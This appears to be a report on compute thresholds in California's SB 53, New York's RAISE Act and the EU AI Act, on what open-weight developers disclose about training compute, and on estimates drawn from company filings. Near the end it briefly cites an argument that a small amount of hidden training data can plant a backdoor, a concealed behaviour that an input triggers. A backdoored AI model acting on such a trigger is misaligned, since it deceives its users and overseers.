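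California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. As signed, it requires developers of models above the threshold to publish a transparency report with each new one, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to disclose the compute figure, but if one publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, that effectively discloses that the model passed 1e26.

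New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute threshold as California's law and an additional test based on training cost. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to California's law. The amended act has a revenue test of $500 million, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. No open-weight model is known to have reached 1e26 FLOP, so neither state law clearly applies to any open-weight model.

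### Has an open-weight developer acknowledged crossing 1e25?

There is no clear case of an open-weight developer publicly acknowledging, under the European rules, that its model passed 1e25 FLOP, but an acknowledgement in a model card or on a legal page could easily have gone unnoticed.

Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1 405B gives its training compute as 3.8e25 FLOP, clearly above the EU's 1e25 threshold for systemic-risk models. Meta published the figure a year before the EU's disclosure duties began. Austria's regulator RTR has since cited about the same number, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article. For Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia published only the inputs needed to estimate training compute, not a total. Mistral's legal pages don't distinguish systemic-risk models from others.

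Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, Meta didn't, and "X", presumably meaning xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models, so xAI probably considers at least one of its models to be systemic-risk, but that could easily be a closed model.

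The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Such a list could confirm whether a particular model is in that category, though it needn't give the model's training compute.

### How much developers choose to publish

| What the developer publishes | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total, parameters, tokens and chip time | Llama 3.1 405B | Check the total by two methods |
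| Parameters and tokens | Nemotron-4 340B, Kimi K2 | Calculate the total |
| Total only | Inflection-2 (closed) | Take the developer's word |
| Weights without a token count | Mistral Large 2, Grok 2, Kimi K3 | Estimate, often within a factor of 2 or 3 at best |
| Weights, data, logs and checkpoints | K2-Horizon | Check the token count against the records |
| All of these, with exact replay | OPEN-1B | Confirm that each step produced the next |

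K2-Horizon is a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The largest model has about 23.6 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gives 2.1e24 FLOP. The dense 32B model used more compute because it has more active parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, but its total of 4.3e24 FLOP is still less than half of 1e25.

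Outsiders can compare the logged steps and training times with the stated number of tokens, and test whether the checkpoints improve as the logs indicate. The data files alone aren't enough to confirm that number, because they hold about one byte per training token and ordinary text takes about four. The files are probably compressed, or the developers used some text more than once.

Because K2-Horizon has a free licence and is below the threshold, its developers probably qualify for the open-source exemption. They would then have to give the authorities less documentation than Mistral does, even though they have published far more.

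Even complete logs can't prove that a particular run produced the released weights. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Different chips add in different orders, and over a long run these differences produce different weights. An outsider who repeats the training can't tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from something the developer left out.

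Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this by fixing the order of every sum and of all the training data, which made the computation somewhat slower. Their company, Gensyn, published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. No single machine could repeat the whole run, so many volunteers would have to divide up the steps. To verify a compute claim, they would need to replay every step, because a developer could hide a long stretch of training between two consecutive published steps, and only a replay of that step would expose it.

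OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters, so reaching 1e25 FLOP would take about 1,000 trillion training tokens. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would have used 3.5e23 FLOP. Nobody has shown that exact replay is affordable for a model hundreds of times larger.

### Reasons to withhold the figure and reasons to publish it

Developers seldom explain why they withhold training compute. When OpenAI left it out of GPT-4's technical report in 2023, it cited competition and safety. Mistral says only that it doesn't discuss its training datasets.

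Disclosing an open-weight model's total training compute also reveals how much text it was trained on, because anyone can count the active parameters. If Moonshot published K3's pre-training FLOP, dividing by 6.25e11 would give the number of tokens. A developer that wants to keep the size of its dataset secret therefore has to withhold the compute total too. Chip counts may be sensitive because they could draw attention to how a Chinese company got its hardware.

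A compute total reveals very little about which methods work. Keeping the methods themselves secret can have commercial value because, as Denain and Wu note, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost.

Publishing total training compute would help companies that modify open-weight models, because the one-third rule depends on it. It would also replace estimates that can be off by a factor of two or three with one that should be accurate to within 30%. For models above 1e25 FLOP, this would take almost no extra work, because the developer already has to calculate the figure for the Commission. Donaghy and colleagues want much more disclosure, because a small amount of hidden data can plant a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a particular input triggers. That is a good argument for releasing data and checkpoints, but not for publishing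 total compute, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

The best argument against relying on training compute is that it measures risk poorly. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. This is a stronger objection to the law than to publishing compute figures, since outsiders need those figures to see how much efficiency has changed.

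### What two share sales revealed

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They disclosed to investors in their filings how much money they spent on research compute, but not the FLOP used for each model.

Denain and Wu used this spending to estimate how little goes to final training runs. To calculate the cost of those runs, they took each released model's FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars. Because developers pay for compute before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released up to one quarter later.

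| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not a filing. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, but this figure is slightly too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3% because its filing leaves out hardware the company owns.

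Most of the remaining spending would never appear in a European compute report, because the Commission excludes exploratory research.

The research budgets in the filings also limit how much compute these companies could have used to train a model. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation in 16-bit, Z.ai's entire research budget for the year would have bought about 9.6e25 FLOP on H800s, and MiniMax's about 6.3e25. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a single run of 1e26 FLOP would still have taken more than half of Z.ai's budget and about 85% of MiniMax's. Final runs took only a small share of either budget, so neither company is likely to have trained a model near 1e26 FLOP in that period.
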